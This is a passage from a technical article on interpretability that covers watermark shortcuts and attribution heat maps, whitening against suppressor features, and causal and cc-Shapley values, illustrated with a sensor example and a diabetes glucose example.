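The researchers then applied five attribution methods to the same test pictures with and without the watermark, and divided the average score in the watermarked area by the average for the whole picture. The ratio was about 2 with a watermark and about 1 without, whichever dataset the network was trained on. For Integrated Gradients, the presence of a watermark explained 70% of the variation in this ratio among confounded and balanced networks. Whether the network had learned that the watermark was informative explained 2%. Attribution to the watermark was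 even higher in networks trained on pictures without watermarks.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much a structure stands out in the picture. When they reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high values, three of the five methods tended to give the watermark less weight, even though the picture was the same and the networks were about as accurate as before. This is expected for Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, because a bright watermark is far from the baseline in the usual encoding and close to it in the reversed one.

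The results are strong evidence against diagnosing a shortcut from a bright patch on a heat map, but they don't show that the scores are unrelated to the network. The researchers took absolute values, which discards the sign. If a network uses the watermark as evidence for "dog", the watermark's pixels might have mostly positive scores, whereas in a balanced network positive and negative scores might cancel. The watermark also affected the networks trained without watermarks, whose results fell from 90% on clean pictures to 87% on balanced ones. The drop from 92% to 79% is much better evidence of a shortcut than any of the heat maps.

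### Removing the correlations first

Suppressors help only because their noise is correlated with the noise in other features, so one might try to remove the correlations before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of doing this in combination with 16 attribution methods. Most of the five were forms of whitening, a linear transformation that makes features uncorrelated and gives them equal variance.

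Their networks had to tell T-shaped from L-shaped blocks in noisy images of 8 by 8 pixels. In one version of the images, smoothing made neighbouring background pixels correlated, so pixels outside the block could help cancel noise inside it. The researchers counted how many of the highest-scoring pixels belonged to the block. Smoothing made the explanations worse on this measure, and three of the five transformations nearly restored the original level on average. The benefit varied a lot between attribution methods.

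In theory, none of those three solves the problem, because for two features like the sensors, the best classifier still gives the suppressor a non-zero weight after each one. Only partial regression, which replaces each feature with the part the others cannot predict, brings that weight to zero, but it was among the least effective methods on the images. Clark and colleagues conclude that whitening does not fundamentally protect against the problem.

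The sensor example also shows what partial regression achieves when it works. The best linear prediction of $x_1$ from $x_2$ is $x_2$, which leaves $x_1 - x_2$ as the new first feature. At readings of 3 and 2, this feature is 1, and the two new features get scores of 1 and 0. But the subtraction has only moved from the model to the preprocessing. The system as a whole still computes $x_1 - x_2$, and a fault in the second sensor would affect it as much as before.

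### Causes in the world

Information about the target is still not the same as causing it, and a score cannot establish either. Sarpong and Commey list three kinds of causal statement that have appeared in published applied papers:

1. A feature caused the prediction to be positive.
2. Raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score.
3. One feature is more important than another for the underlying phenomenon.

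They write that no standard attribution method supports any of these statements without strong assumptions about how the data arose. They are right about the third, but the first two are about the model, so we can settle them by running it. The second is false even for the two sensors, because the first sensor's score is 3, but raising its reading by one unit raises the output by only 1. The first statement is true of that sensor if zero stands for its absence, because replacing its reading with 0 changes the output from 1 to −2.

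A model can also ignore a real cause. Suppose salt ($X$) affects the risk of a stroke ($Y$) only by raising blood pressure ($M$). Raskutti and colleagues describe the simplest version of this chain, $X \to M \to Y$, in which $M = X$ and $Y = M$. A model that receives both $X$ and $M$ can predict $Y$ perfectly from $M$ alone. If it does, Integrated Gradients gives $X$ a score of zero. That score is correct for the model, but a patient would be wrong to conclude from it that salt is harmless.

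Raskutti and colleagues prove that a feature assigned at random, as in a clinical trial, is associated with the target if and only if it causes the target, but an attribution score cannot replace such an experiment.

### Causal Shapley values

Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020, take account of how features affect one another. They use the usual Shapley formula with

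$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[F(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big]$$

Here the intervention changes features in the world rather than just the numbers entered into the model, so any features that depend on the changed ones also change. Calculating this requires a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects.

In the chain, suppose $X$ and $M$ are both 1 and their averages are 0. Setting $X$ to 1 also sets $M$ to 1, so it raises the expected output of the model $F = M$ from 0 to 1. $X$ and $M$ each have a causal Shapley value of 1/2. The model does not use $X$, so a non-zero causal Shapley value does not prove that the model uses the feature.

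Causal Shapley values also don't show that a feature causes the target, because $v$ measures the effect on the prediction. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show that they still give credit to a suppressor. In their example, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, $Y$ is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise. In this model, 15% of patients have diabetes and breakfast has no effect on who they are.

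Among patients with a reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is over 99% for one who ate 20 grams of carbohydrate at breakfast, but below 0.1% for one who ate 100 grams, whose breakfast explains the reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast a negative score, as if it protected against diabetes. Statisticians call this collider bias, in which two independent causes become associated once we know their common effect.

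Martin and Haufe's remedy is to observe the feature in question but set the others by intervention. The cc-Shapley value of feature $j$ is the usual Shapley average, over all sets $S$ of other features, of the difference

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(X_S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S)]$$

If someone forces the patient's glucose to 130, the reading and the breakfast no longer give any information about diabetes, so the breakfast's score is zero. Knowing about the breakfast still helps the doctor interpret the glucose reading, so that knowledge counts towards the reading's score.

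The two sensors show how the methods differ. Suppose $s$ and $n$ are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the noise that the second sensor records is a cause of the first reading. At readings of 3 and 2, the formulas give:

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Causal Shapley value | 2 | −1 |
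| Conditional Shapley value | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| cc-Shapley value | 1.25 | 0 |

The cc-Shapley values no longer add up to the output of 1 because the method treats the feature and its context differently, a consequence Martin and Haufe accept. They prove that a feature gets a value of zero if the causal graph makes it independent of the target.

They also tested the idea on 3,000 random linear models with eight features each. When one feature was mainly a common effect of another feature and the target, observing it usually changed the other feature's apparent importance a lot, while setting it by intervention did not. In real measurements of proteins in cells, the protein PKC had a slight positive association with the target protein. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, but its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. This fits the theory, although nobody knows the correct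 scores for the real data.

All of this depends on having the right causal graph, which we often cannot infer from data alone. Let $Y$ be a secret bit, $x_2$ a random key, and $x_1$ the encrypted message, which is 1 if exactly one of the other two is 1. The key is a suppressor, and its cc-Shapley value is zero. In the example with two fair coins, $Y$ is 1 if exactly one lands heads. Both $x_1$ and $x_2$ cause the outcome there, and both get non-zero cc-Shapley values. Yet the two cases produce the same data, so we can decide whether $x_2$ deserves credit only if we know how the data arose.

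In the random linear models, an algorithm could recover the graph from the data, but only because the noise was not normally distributed. Martin and Haufe also assume that no hidden variable affects several of the measured ones. They note that a causal graph over pixels makes little sense, because the same pixel shows something different in each photograph. The number of feature sets is another obstacle, since each set requires fitting two models.

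A non-zero cc-Shapley value doesn't show that a feature causes the outcome either. The glucose reading has a non-zero value because diabetes raises glucose, but raising the reading would not give anyone diabetes. A related method, do-Shapley, intervenes on the feature as well as its context. It assigns zero to both glucose and breakfast because neither causes diabetes in this example.

cc-Shapley values also describe the target rather than any particular network. They use the best possible predictions from each set of features, so they are the same whether a hospital's network reads the breakfast entry or ignores it.
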